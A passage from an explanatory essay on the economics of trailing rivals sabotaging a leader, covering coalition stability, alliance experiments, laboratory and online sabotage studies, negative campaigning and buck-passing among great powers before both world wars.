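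The more realistic assumption is probably the one that matches the remaining members' interests. After one rival leaves a coalition of four, the other three get 19.89 each if they stay together and 19.25 each if they split up, so they should stay together. After one leaves a coalition of three, the remaining two do better if they split up. A rival that anticipates this would leave a coalition of four but not a coalition of three.

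Bloch also describes a game in which farsighted players propose coalitions in turn. If the four rivals played it, the first would choose to stay out, knowing that the other three would then join forces. It would get 22.11 and the others 19.89 each. The leader would face nearly as much sabotage as from a coalition of all four, but each rival would want to be the first to announce that it was staying out.

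### Mergers and treaties

Merging firms can have the same problem as the coalition of two. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that some mergers reduce the merging firms' combined profits. Economists call this the merger paradox. The merged firm produces less to raise the price, and its competitors respond by producing more.

For example, four identical firms with constant costs would earn 16 each in a market with a straight-line demand curve where a monopolist would earn 100. If two merge, they earn 12.5 each and the two outsiders earn 25 each. If three merge, they earn 14.8 each and the outsider earns 44.4. Only a merger of all four raises the members' profits, to 25 each. Under these assumptions, a merger always lowers its members' profits if it includes less than 80 per cent of the firms. A merger binds the firms that take part, whereas a member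 of a sabotage coalition can usually stop contributing.

Environmental treaties are a closer parallel, because no higher authority can force countries to join or comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed two models of such treaties and found that when many countries share the resource, a treaty can achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately.

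Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but the limit depends on the problem and may be below three in one case and 200 or more in another. In the worked example, three trailing rivals are already too many if the remaining two keep cooperating when one leaves. Each of the three gets 27.3 from full cooperation, but one would get 29.2 by leaving the sabotage to the other two. With only two rivals, each gets 41 from cooperating and 40.4 from acting separately, so neither gains by leaving.

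*International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus 2004) lists three conditions for a stable treaty. Each member must be better off than without the treaty, no member can gain by leaving, and no member can gain by staying in and breaking the rules. The coalition of two fails the first condition, and all the coalitions in the table fail the second.

Countries readily sign treaties that require little of them. Finus counted 186 parties to the framework convention on climate change, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions, but only 38 countries originally accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Studies suggested that even these limits were close to what the countries would have emitted anyway. Trailing rivals might likewise all agree that the leader is dangerous without doing any more sabotage than they would have otherwise.

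### Allies who must fight each other later

Allies who beat the leader may still have to fight each other for the prize, and if they expect that fight, they have less reason to try to win it. Together with free-riding, this creates what economists call the alliance puzzle. Alliances are common, even though in simple models two parties gain nothing by joining forces against a third. Bloch credits the result from these models to several economists, including Esteban and Sákovics in 2003, and notes that it can change if allies are more effective together than apart.

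*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) used a version with a prize of 450. Players A and B form an alliance against C, and the raffle rule determines which side wins. If A and B win, they either split the prize equally or fight a second raffle contest for all of it. The next table compares the predictions with what would happen if all three fought alone.

| Arrangement | Combined effort of A and B | C's effort | Chance that A or B gets the prize | Expected payoff for A and for B | Expected payoff for C |
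|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight alone | 200 | 100 | 67% | 50 each | 50 |
| A and B split the prize | 50 | 100 | 33% | 50 each | 200 |
| A and B fight over the prize | 18 | 72 | 20% | 13.5 each | 288 |

The allies gain nothing from their alliance even if they split the prize peacefully, because each exerts less effort when it will receive only half and can rely on the other. If they expect to fight over the prize afterwards, beating C is worth only 112.5 to each, since each will spend 112.5 on a second contest that it has an even chance of winning. C benefits most and would rather face the alliance than two separate opponents.

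Ke and colleagues' players spend on effort rather than sabotage, but the prospect of a later fight discourages sabotage too. If the four trailing rivals expected to compete in a raffle contest once the leader had lost, they would spend three-quarters of the prize's value on it, so each would gain 6.25 from the leader's defeat instead of 25. Acting separately, they would carry out 0.5 units of sabotage instead of 3, and the amount that would be best for them as a group would fall from 8 to 3.

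*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that alliances can be worthwhile if the parties have limited budgets of intermediate size. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict* (Garfinkel, 2004) points out that free-riding within alliances also makes the wider conflict less severe. Four equal contestants fighting alone for a prize of 100 each expect a payoff of 6.25. If they form two pairs, and the members of the winning pair then fight each other for the prize, each expects 9.4. This gain depends on free-riding in both pairs, so it does not help rivals who face a single leader.

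### The brothers-in-arms experiment

In a 2010 version of their study, Ke and colleagues had 240 students play for real money. In the main treatments, two allies faced a single player for 12 rounds, with new partners and opponents drawn at random each time. The players chose their efforts separately, and a wheel of fortune determined the winner. In one treatment, allies who won split the prize of 450 equally, and in another they fought each other for it. A further group played this two-person contest without having been allies.

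In the last six rounds of the equal-split treatment, the allies together spent about 148, well above the 50 that the theory predicted, and the single player spent about 137. The prospect of a later fight did not significantly change the allies' effort, although 48 per cent of the allies who faced one said they had tried to free-ride on their partner, compared with 31 per cent when the split was peaceful. Allies who fought each other spent about as much as strangers did.

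The published version of *Brothers in arms* reported instead that former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did, and that expecting this fight reduced their joint effort against the opponent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), the allies together provided only half as much effort as the single player even when they knew they would split the prize peacefully.

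A second experiment by the same economists supports the published result. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), victorious allies could choose between a peaceful split and a fight. When the split was unequal, disadvantaged players often chose to fight, even though this lowered their expected payoff. Their partners anticipated this, and the alliance put less effort into beating its opponent. Fights were also more likely when one ally had contributed much more than the other.

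The Max Planck Society advised allies to agree on how to divide the spoils before the conflict begins, but a promise alone may not be enough. In some treatments in the second experiment, allies had to declare beforehand whether they intended to split the prize peacefully. When the declarations were public, most allies promised peace, but fights were no less common.

### Paying rivals to join

A coalition could pay reluctant rivals to take part. In the worked example, a coalition of three and its outsider have a combined payoff of 81.8, while a coalition of four has 82. The three could therefore pay the outsider slightly more than the 22.11 it gets by staying out and still gain a little. But each of the three could then demand the same amount, because it too would get 22.11 by leaving. Satisfying all four would take 88.5, more than the 82 they have to divide. Coalitions of two and three fail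 for the same reason.

Side payments work better when one rival can sabotage the leader more cheaply than another. In the earlier example with strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger rival spent 6.66 on damage that the weaker could have done for 3.33. If it paid the weaker rival 5 to do it, each would be better off by about 1.7.

Either side could still cheat, by taking the money and doing nothing or by refusing to pay once the work is done. Finus suggests paying in small instalments, so that neither side can gain much by cheating before the other notices. If several rivals are supposed to pay, they may also free-ride on each other. Industrialised countries promised money to help developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but roughly 12 to 16 per cent of the contributions were outstanding each year.

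### Matching commitments

Rivals could instead promise to match each other's sabotage. If each of the four added one unit for every unit that another rival chose to contribute, a rival that contributed one unit would cause four units of damage. Each rival would then gain by contributing more until the total reached the joint optimum of 8.

A rival might still refuse to make the promise and let the others contribute. To prevent this, the four could agree that nobody has to contribute unless everyone signs. A rival that refused would then get 19.25 instead of 20.5, so it would sign. Many environmental treaties contain a similar clause. For example, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for 55 per cent of the original signatories' emissions had ratified it.

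But the threat to cancel the agreement has to be credible. If one rival refused, the other three would do better to go ahead without it. A rival that expected them to go ahead would refuse, unless the clause prevented them from doing so.

Governments can make their promises more credible by putting their reputations at stake. Bloch describes models in which a country that abandons an ally incurs an "honor cost". One early study found that only 27 per cent of allies honoured their commitments, but later researchers put the figure close to 75 per cent after checking what each treaty required. Sabotage makes such promises harder to enforce because saboteurs usually work in secret, and a rival that complained in public about a partner's broken promise would have to reveal the plot.

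### Repeated dealings

If the rivals expect to work together for years, they can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Suppose the contest in the worked example takes place every year, and all four have agreed to buy 2 units each. A member that secretly bought none would gain 1.38 that year. If the others found out and the coalition collapsed, the cheat would lose 1.25 in every later year. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as members value each year at least 52 per cent as much as the year before. If there is an even chance each year that the contest will end for good, they value the next year at most half as much, so cheating is worthwhile.

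A less ambitious agreement is easier to sustain. If the four aim for 5 units instead of 8, each gets 20.2 a year and needs to value the next year only 34 per cent as much as the current one to keep to the agreement. Finus argues that environmental treaties with modest targets can achieve more than ambitious ones because more countries join and comply.

But members may not carry out the threat to end the coalition. After someone has cheated, all four would still be better off cooperating than acting separately, so the cheat can propose that they resume cooperating. One model in Barrett's 1994 paper is limited to treaties that survive this kind of renegotiation, and these too achieve little when many countries are involved.

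For repetition to deter free-riding, the rivals must also expect further rounds. A rival who free-rides has no later cooperation to lose if a single act of sabotage ends the leader's bid, or if the leader is about to win for good.

### Benefits reserved for members

A coalition can offer its members benefits that outsiders do not get, such as access to shared research or a trade agreement. In the worked example, a member of the coalition of four gains 1.61 by leaving, so a private benefit worth more than that would keep it in.

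Finus recommends linking environmental treaties to agreements of this kind. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, bans trade in the controlled substances with countries that have not joined. Shared research can suit trailing rivals particularly well. If it strengthens every member, each gains ground on the leader and on any outsider, so a rival that stays out misses the benefit and faces tougher competition.

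The members remain competitors for the prize, though. A rival with better technology than the others has little to learn from them and would be helping them catch up. Existing members may also want to keep the group small to protect their advantage, but this would leave out some of the rivals whose help they need against the leader. A country can also be hard to exclude from a trade agreement or defence pact it has already joined.

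### One large member

A single large rival may carry out all the sabotage without any agreement, as in the example with strengths of 3 and 1. If one of the four trailing rivals had a strength of 2.5 and the others 0.5 each, the strongest would carry out 5.9 units of sabotage alone, and the leader's chance of winning would fall to 12.6 per cent.

The large rival may not want partners, however. In an experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), players in a three-way contest could choose whether to form an alliance. Weakly motivated players wanted to join to free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who preferred to stand alone. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2013), an earlier version of the study, players coped better with free-riding in alliances they had chosen than in those the experimenters imposed. When strongly motivated players had to join an alliance, they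 spent even more than before, while their partners spent less.

The smaller rivals also have little reason to help the large rival if they fear it as much as they fear the leader. In the example, sabotage raises the large rival's chance of winning from 31 to 55 per cent, making it the new favourite.

### How the leader can split a coalition

A leader can try to buy off a coalition member. Suppose three of the four equal rivals have formed a coalition. If one member leaves, the other two do better apart, so the coalition collapses and the leader's chance of winning rises from 11.5 to 20 per cent. The departing member loses only 0.64, while the leader gains about 8.5. The other three rivals lose 4.1 in total, so even together they could not outbid the leader. The leader can offer more because the collapse saves 3.66 units of sabotage, which helped the rivals only by harming the leader.

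Bribing one of the four equal rivals achieves nothing if they are already acting separately, because the other three will still buy 3 units. A bribe can achieve a lot if the rivals depend on one large member. In the example where one rival has a strength of 2.5, that rival would lose 3.9 by withdrawing, and the leader's chance of winning would rise by 15.6 percentage points.

Instead of paying, a leader can offer to join forces with one rival against another. Bloch describes a model by Niou and Ordeshook in which countries that together hold at least half of all resources can seize the rest. If three countries have 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the two smaller ones can threaten the largest, but the largest can respond by offering to split one rival's resources with the other. Niou and Ordeshook showed that a country survives in this model if and only if it is essential, meaning that some winning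 coalition would fail without it. All three countries here are essential. If the shares were 40, 30, 25 and 5 per cent, the smallest country would not be essential, because no winning coalition would need it.

Sharing technology with one rival is another way to break up a coalition, but an unconditional gift can backfire. If the leader doubled one rival's strength from 1 to 2, that rival would gain more from sabotage. It would keep sabotaging the leader until the leader's chance of winning fell to 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when the four equal rivals act separately.

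The leader could instead provide access that it can withdraw if the recipient takes part in sabotage. Suppose it offers this access to one member of the coalition of three, which doubles that member's strength. The other two then do slightly better acting separately, so the coalition collapses. The recipient's payoff rises from 19.9 to 32 and the leader's chance rises from 11.5 to 20 per cent, while the other rivals have a 16 per cent chance each. They may also start to sabotage the recipient, which is now a more dangerous competitor.

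A leader's threats can deter even a coalition that every rival wants to join. Each of the four equal rivals gets 12.5 without sabotage and would gain 8 more from a coalition of all four. If the leader threatens whoever moves first with a loss of 10, no member will want to begin, even if it is sure that the others will follow. The members could agree to share the loss, so that each would lose 2.5 and still be better off than without sabotage. The leader would then need to threaten a loss of more than 32 to deter them. But once the first mover had been punished, the others would be tempted not to compensate it.

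An alliance could also promise to defend any member that the leader attacks. In the models Bloch reviews, such a promise can deter an attacker if allies would lose enough by breaking it. It may also encourage the protected member to take greater risks and draw its allies into a conflict they did not want, which is known as entrapment.

Members could avoid having a first mover by all acting at the same time. But they would have to share their plans in advance, and any of them could then sell the plans to the leader.

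## Evidence from experiments and elections

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so economists have little data on sabotage outside the laboratory. When Chowdhury and Gürtler reviewed the literature in 2015, they found almost no field studies outside sport. One exception was a survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey, which measured help rather than sabotage. Employees helped each other less when their pay depended on how well they did compared with their colleagues.

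In theory, each contestant should sabotage less as the number of contestants grows, and most of the remaining sabotage should target the leader. Laboratory experiments have tested both predictions, but the ones that varied the number of contestants used general sabotage, which harms all the saboteur's rivals at once. Election campaigns fit Konrad's argument better, because candidates usually attack a particular opponent.

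### Larger groups in the laboratory

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, varied the number of contestants in a tournament where people could sabotage each other. Participants did sabotage each other, but the number of contestants had virtually no effect on how much.

Harbring and Irlenbusch found that tournament size had no effect on sabotage, as they had predicted. The sabotage harmed all rivals at once, so it worked like effort, and in their model the incentive for it does not weaken as the tournament grows. Their result is therefore not evidence against Konrad's argument.

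According to Stäbler, no earlier experiment had tested a model that predicts that the number of contestants, when known, affects sabotage. Stäbler analysed the choices of 195 people in 52 groups of three or five that stayed together for 35 rounds. In every round, each person received 200 points and could spend up to 100 on effort and up to 100 on sabotage. The winner received another 200 points, worth 18 euros.

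Each person's performance was their own effort divided by one plus the total sabotage they suffered, and the raffle rule turned these performances into chances of winning. The instructions called the two activities "Option A" and "Option B". To make sabotage destructive rather than just another way to win, Stäbler also donated more to charity when a group's total performance was higher.

A random draw decided which members of a group competed in each round, so a contest in a group of five could have one to five contestants. In 20 of the rounds, participants chose their effort and sabotage separately for every possible number of contestants before the draw.

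For a prize of W and m contestants, where m is at least two, the model predicts that each will choose this amount of sabotage:

s = W/m² − 1/(m − 1)

The table shows the predictions for a prize of 200.

| Contestants (m) | Predicted effort | Predicted sabotage by each | Predicted sabotage suffered by each | Actual sabotage by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 49 | 49 | Below prediction |
| 3 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 43.4 | Above prediction |
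| 4 | 37.5 | 12.2 | 36.5 | Above prediction |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 31 | Above prediction |

Sabotage fell as the number of contestants rose, but much less steeply than predicted. Stäbler estimated that each additional contestant reduced it by about 4.8 points, compared with a predicted average of nearly 14. Effort fell by about 6.4 points per additional contestant, close to the predicted 6.

Excess sabotage does more harm in a larger contest because it has more victims. If five contestants each spend one more point on sabotage, each suffers four more points of sabotage from the others. Stäbler therefore disputed Konrad's description of sabotage as a small-number phenomenon and advised organisers not to rely on extra contestants to curb it.

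### Why people sabotaged too much

Stäbler offered two possible reasons for the excess. One is that some people may be spiteful, meaning they enjoy harming others. The same spending on general sabotage harms more people in a larger contest, so it gives a spiteful person more satisfaction. Stäbler measured spite in a separate task in which participants could destroy other people's points. Other things being equal, participants with the highest possible spite score committed about 30 points more sabotage than those with the lowest.

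People may also enjoy winning more when they beat more opponents. But this should make them exert more effort than predicted too, and their effort stayed close to the prediction.

Neither explanation accounts for the two-person contests, in which people sabotaged less than predicted. Mistakes may have contributed to the excess sabotage in larger contests. Because the prediction was only 7.8 and nobody could choose less than zero, careless choices would tend to raise the average.

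### When participants did not know the number

In the other 15 rounds, participants did not know how many people they would face and had to choose a single level of sabotage. These rounds are a useful check because they compare different people in groups of different sizes, whereas someone who fills in separate amounts for two, three, four and five contestants may feel that the amounts ought to differ.

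When each member had a 75 per cent chance of competing, the model predicted sabotage of 30.5 in groups of three and 14.4 in groups of five. In the last eight of these rounds, sabotage averaged 37 and 20.7. Both averages were higher than predicted, but the gap between them was 16.3, almost exactly the predicted 16.1.

When each member had only a 25 per cent chance of competing, the model predicted more sabotage in the larger groups (25.5) than in groups of three (19.2). Members of a group of three would often have had no opponent, so they had less reason to spend on sabotage. In practice, the larger groups sabotaged slightly less, though the difference was not statistically significant.

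Stäbler published a later version of the study in 2025 with the same main conclusion, that hiding the number of contestants can raise total performance.

### How far to trust the predicted levels

Stäbler's formula gives only approximate predictions. If all three contestants in a contest follow it, each comes out 0.5 points ahead on average. But if two follow it and the third spends nothing on sabotage and only 12.6 points on effort, the third comes out 0.9 points ahead. The formula therefore doesn't quite describe an equilibrium with three contestants, or with four or five. The gains from deviating are tiny compared with a prize of 200, so participants may not have noticed them.

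Another three-person experiment produced far less sabotage than predicted. *Do Output-Dependent Prizes Alleviate the Sabotage Problem in Tournaments?* (2022) describes a classroom study in which 57 students competed for fixed prizes in a single round. The model predicted that each student would choose 24 units of effort and 24 of general sabotage. On average, the students chose 29 units of effort but only 4.5 of sabotage.

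One possible reason is the wording. These students had to say outright whether they wanted to sabotage the others, help them or do neither, whereas Stäbler's participants chose between neutral labels. The two experiments also differed in their prizes and number of rounds. Since such details may greatly affect how much people sabotage, comparing group sizes within one experiment is more informative than comparing the amount of sabotage with the predicted level.

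The classroom study also had a version in which the prizes grew with the group's total output. The model predicted neither sabotage nor help, but the 66 students in that version helped each other by 6 units on average. People may therefore be reluctant to sabotage a rival if doing so also reduces the prize.

### Sabotage that harms every rival

Stäbler's experiment only partly tests the public-good problem, because its sabotage was general too. Suppose one of five equal contestants cuts the performance of the other four by 10 per cent. Its own chance of winning rises from 20 to 21.7 per cent, and each rival's falls to 19.6 per cent. If it instead cuts only one rival's performance by 10 per cent, that rival's chance falls to 18.4 per cent, and the other four contestants, including the saboteur, each have a 20.4 per cent chance.

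Stäbler argued that the dispersion effect still occurs with general sabotage, because each rival gains from the damage to the others. But in the example, each rival loses more from the damage to its own performance than it gains.

In Stäbler's model, sabotage falls with group size partly because several people sabotage each victim, and another unit of sabotage achieves less when others have already done a lot of damage. As the group grows from two to five contestants, the predicted amount of sabotage each person commits therefore falls by 84 per cent, but the amount each person suffers falls by only about a third. Each contestant relies partly on the others' sabotage, as a free-rider would, but no contestant is better off because someone else has committed sabotage.

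### Whom people sabotage

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) tested directed sabotage in groups of three. In the first stage of each round, participants decided separately for each opponent whether to raise that opponent's cost of effort. In the second stage, they chose their efforts, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner by the raffle rule. Each group played 30 rounds together.

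Some groups had one "favourite" and two "underdogs", whose effort cost 40 per cent more than the favourite's. Others had two favourites and one underdog, or three equal players. In the experiment's currency, the winner received 1,000 more than each loser, while sabotaging an opponent cost only 5.

The damage was a public good for the victim's two opponents. In the model, the favourite in a group with one favourite and no sabotage has a 47.4 per cent chance of winning, and each underdog has a 26.3 per cent chance. If one underdog sabotages the favourite, the chances become 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Each underdog gains about 21 after the cost of effort, but only the saboteur bears the sabotage cost of 5.

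An underdog gains about 21 by sabotaging the favourite, at a cost of 5, even if the other underdog does the same. Neither therefore has a reason to leave the sabotage to the other. Harbring and colleagues calculated that all players should sabotage both opponents in every round. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether free-riding makes costly sabotage less common, but it shows whom people choose to attack.

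The next table gives the percentage of opportunities in which players committed each kind of sabotage. In half of the groups, players learned who had sabotaged them.

| Group | Saboteur and target | Saboteurs anonymous | Saboteurs named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against favourite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
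| One favourite, two underdogs | Favourite against underdog | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Underdog against favourite | 49.5% | 43.2% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against favourite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |

A lone favourite suffered more sabotage than the underdogs, as the theory of targeting suggests. When saboteurs were anonymous, its opponents sabotaged it 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for each underdog. The gap arose partly because the favourite, whose only targets were underdogs, committed less sabotage than they did. The underdogs' preference for attacking the favourite over each other was statistically significant only when saboteurs were named.

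The favourite also stayed ahead. In the anonymous groups, it won 43.3 per cent of the contests, while each underdog won 28.3 per cent.

Underdogs sabotaged a favourite less often when there were two favourites. Harbring and colleagues attributed this to resignation, since an underdog may see little hope of beating both. The dispersion effect could also have contributed, because weakening one favourite helps the other. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since adding a second favourite both worsens the underdog's chances and lets another strong opponent benefit from the sabotage.

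### Retaliation in the laboratory

When players learned who had sabotaged them, they often retaliated in the next round. In groups with both favourites and underdogs, naming saboteurs also reduced total sabotage. When there was only one favourite, it cut the share of opportunities underdogs took to sabotage that player by 18 percentage points.

Naming saboteurs did not reduce sabotage among three equal players, who attacked in 54.4 per cent of cases when saboteurs were named and 48 per cent when they were anonymous. It also did not make the favourite in a group with two underdogs attack less often. Trailing rivals may be more cautious when the leader can identify them, but the leader may have less to fear from being identified.

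Players can also learn during a contest who is most dangerous. *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* (Gürtler, Münster and Nieken, 2013) reports a three-person experiment in which participants who saw the interim results mainly sabotaged the leader. Stäbler cites this work as evidence that an organiser can reduce sabotage by keeping interim results secret.

Researchers disagree more about who commits sabotage than about who its victims are. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019) reviewed earlier studies and found some agreement that able contestants are the more likely victims. Several studies identified less able contestants as the main saboteurs, but Harbring and colleagues found evidence of a "battle of the giants", in which strong contestants mainly sabotage each other.

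### Sabotage in online contests

Riedl and colleagues also studied directed sabotage outside the laboratory, in 511 weekly design contests over ten years, with about 300 entries in each. Designers could rate each other's work, and the host chose a winner from among the highest-rated entries. A designer could sabotage a rival by giving the rival's entry the lowest possible score.

To identify strategic ratings, the researchers compared how people rated designs in weeks when they had entered the contest and weeks when they had not. The dataset contained 38 million ratings from about 75,000 people.

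Sabotage was uncommon overall but widespread among the most able designers, who were both the main saboteurs and the main victims. Larger contests had more sabotage, contrary to Konrad's prediction. Riedl and colleagues calculated that, without ratings that might have been strategic, a different entry would have won 12 per cent of all contests and 25 per cent of close ones. These figures reflect both the high scores entrants gave their own work and the low scores they gave their rivals.

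Sabotage may have persisted in such large contests because giving a bad score takes almost no time, so even a very small benefit could make it worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, halving the cost of sabotage doubled the number of rivals at which it stopped. If the cost is almost zero, that number could be far above 300.

Entrants could also sabotage many rivals in the same contest. Suppose one of ten equal contestants can eliminate opponents one at a time. Eliminating the first raises its chance of winning from 10 to 11.1 per cent, and eliminating the fifth raises it from 16.7 to 20 per cent. Each elimination is worth more than the one before because fewer contestants remain to share the benefit. In Riedl and colleagues' model, anyone who finds it worthwhile to sabotage one strong rival therefore sabotages all of them.

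Attacking every strong rival is close to general sabotage, so few serious competitors gain without being attacked themselves. The study shows that a large field does not prevent sabotage that takes few resources and that people can repeat against many rivals. It provides less evidence about attacks on a single leader that take many resources.

Riedl and colleagues used a change in the contest's rules to estimate that doubling the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes raised the probability of sabotage by 2.2 percentage points.

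### Attacks in elections

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari ran a field experiment during a mayoral race in Italy to test whether bystanders gain from political attacks (*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*). A challenger attacked the incumbent, while a third main candidate neither attacked nor was attacked.

When one candidate attacked the incumbent, the attacker lost support and the third candidate gained substantially. The attack did the incumbent no measurable harm. A survey experiment with fictitious candidates also showed a gain for the candidate who stayed out. Party loyalty and tactical voting could not explain that gain, because the fictitious race involved neither. People who saw the attack thought the attacker was less cooperative and more extreme.

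This is direct evidence that a bystander can gain from someone else's attack. However, the third candidate gained mainly because the attacker became less popular, whereas bystanders in Konrad's model gain because the victim becomes weaker.

The raffle rule also implies that a failed attack helps the leader more than the bystander. Suppose a leader of strength 2 faces two rivals of strength 1, and one rival loses a fifth of its strength by launching an attack that fails. The bystander's chance of winning rises from 25 to 26.3 per cent, and the leader's rises from 50 to 52.6 per cent. In the Italian race, however, the third candidate gained most, perhaps because voters who disliked both the incumbent and the attack had only one other serious candidate to choose.

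A backlash gives each challenger another reason to let someone else attack, because it falls entirely on the attacker, as a leader's retaliation against a saboteur does. But this backlash came from voters, who also decided the election. A firm that sabotages a competitor in a patent race may face legal penalties, but it does not need the competitor's supporters to like it.

### Two candidates or more

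The Italian experiment measured the effects of an attack. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (2016), Gandhi, Iorio and Urban instead studied how often candidates choose to attack, using television advertisements from US non-presidential primaries between 2000 and 2008. They expected the dispersion effect to make attacks rarer in races with more than two candidates.

Negative advertising was more than twice as likely in two-candidate races as in larger ones. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to testing Konrad's prediction, because the attacks were aimed at particular rivals and the candidates' careers were at stake.

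The election evidence is not conclusive, however, because nobody assigned the number of candidates at random. Two-candidate races may be closer or more bitter for other reasons. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as how much the candidates spend, but probably not for every reason a third candidate decides to run.

The result also doesn't show whether candidates were waiting for someone else to attack. Adding a third candidate could make attacks a worse use of money, so candidates might switch from negative to positive advertising even if they expected no one else to attack.

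### What remains untested

None of these experiments holds a leader's strength fixed while varying the number of trailing rivals who can pay to sabotage the leader. The worked example suggests a test in which a computer plays a leader of strength 4 and one, two or four participants share a combined strength of 4. If the participants cared only about winning, they should buy a total of 8, 5.07 and 3 units of sabotage, respectively.

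An experiment could also test whether rivals wait for each other by comparing groups of four rivals in which all can sabotage the leader with groups in which only one can. In the worked example, the total should be 3 units in both cases, because one rival's spending replaces another's. If four rivals bought less sabotage than one did, they would probably be leaving too much to each other. If they bought more, spite or eagerness to act might be outweighing the temptation to free-ride, much as some people in the volunteer's dilemma experiments paid to help although others could have.

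The laboratory experiments also gave participants no financial reason to care which opponent beat them. A new experiment could test whether a shared fear of the leader can keep sabotage from falling as the number of rivals grows, by imposing an extra loss on every trailing rival if the leader won. If the rivals cared only about avoiding a loss of 100, the worked example predicts that they would buy 8 units in total, whether there were one, two or four of them.

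## How states have shared the work of stopping a rival

Governments have often had to decide who should stop a state that was growing strong enough to dominate the rest. They can build up their own forces or form alliances against it. Scholars of international relations call this balancing. If it succeeds, every threatened state keeps its independence, including those that contributed nothing. Theorists of collective action therefore treat balancing as a public good and expect it to be "chronically under-provided", as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth explain in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007).

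Balancing is broader than sabotage, because a country that buys tanks to counter a rising power also gains protection from its other neighbours. Fighting the rising power is closer to directed sabotage, because it weakens one state and helps everyone threatened by it.

Kaufman and colleagues explain which states should be expected to bear the burden of stopping a rising power. Its neighbours are its most likely victims and can defend themselves with fairly few resources, while distant states must first spend resources moving their forces, so they tend to leave the work to the neighbours. The weakest states can contribute so little that they may hide or side with the rising power. This matches the models in which the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides most of the effort.

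States have not always stopped a rival from dominating them. In the ancient and non-European systems that Kaufman and colleagues studied, including those of Assyria, Rome and early China, one state repeatedly came to dominate. Free-riding is one possible reason, but states may also have misjudged who the main threat was, or feared a weaker neighbour more than a stronger but distant power.

Levy and Thompson found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) that coalitions against a would-be dominant power have been frequent in Europe. But states have seldom joined forces against the leading sea power, and have more often allied with it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory. Other states therefore had a smaller stake in stopping the leading sea power, even when it was far ahead.

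### Passing the buck and joining the fight

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz described two opposite mistakes that states make when there are several great powers. One is buck-passing, or relying on others to stop a rising power. The other is chain-ganging, in which states tie themselves so closely to their allies that one country's war draws in the rest. Waltz blamed chain-ganging for the First World War and buck-passing for the Second, but did not explain when to expect each.

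Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argued that how quickly states help an ally under attack depends on whether their governments believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attack looks easy, the ally could fall within weeks, so its partners must help immediately. If defence looks strong, the partners can wait, because they expect the ally to hold out alone and even a victorious attacker to be exhausted. Neither pattern should arise when there are only two great powers, because neither power can leave the other to a third or depends on its small allies for survival.

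Suppose a rising power attacks country A. Country B would lose 100 if A fell and 30 by helping A. If defence is strong, A might have a 90 per cent chance of holding out alone and a 95 per cent chance with B's help. That help is worth only 5 to B, so B leaves A to fight alone. If attack is strong, A's chances might be 20 per cent alone and 70 per cent with help. Helping is then worth 50 to B, so B joins the fight.

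Russia's behaviour in 1914 illustrates chain-ganging. Germany planned to attack France first, so Russia could have waited while the two wore each other down. As late as 1910, Russian officers had resisted French requests for an early offensive. They later believed that the fighting in the west would end quickly and that France's defeat would leave Russia to face Germany alone. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. Germany moved two army corps from the west to meet the attack, which may have slightly eased the pressure on France. Russia lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

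Stalin was in a similar position in 1939, but he left France and Britain to fight Germany. He expected them to hold out for a long time, and thought that a German victory would be so costly that the Soviet Union would emerge stronger than either side. During the Munich crisis of 1938, he had offered to help Czechoslovakia only if France did too. Neutral Poland would have kept most German and Soviet forces apart, so France would have done most of the fighting. France's collapse in 1940 astonished Stalin, and a year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

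France and Britain also tried to shift the burden of defence onto each other. According to Christensen and Snyder, French leaders preferred not to extend the Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, because a complete line might have encouraged Britain to rely on French defences. Britain's war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, suggested announcing irrevocably that no British army would come, so that France would have to finish the line. This is the strategy of Varian's first mover, who refuses to contribute and leaves the other player to do so.

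### Buck-passing or delay?

The main objection to this account of the 1930s is that Britain and France were putting off the work more than passing it to each other. Savic and Shirkey argue this in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, using a formal model and a study of 1936 to 1938. Both countries were rearming and hoped to be in a better position to confront Germany by 1940. A country with no allies might have made the same choice, so their delay alone is not evidence of free-riding.

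The dispute over the Maginot Line suggests that both motives played a part. Whatever the reason, the delay weakened France's military position. If France had fought in September 1938, Germany would have needed most of its army to overcome 34 Czechoslovak divisions, and Christensen and Snyder put France's advantage in the west at seven to one. A year later, the Czechoslovak divisions were gone, Germany had 35 divisions in the west instead of 8, and its frontier defences had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283.

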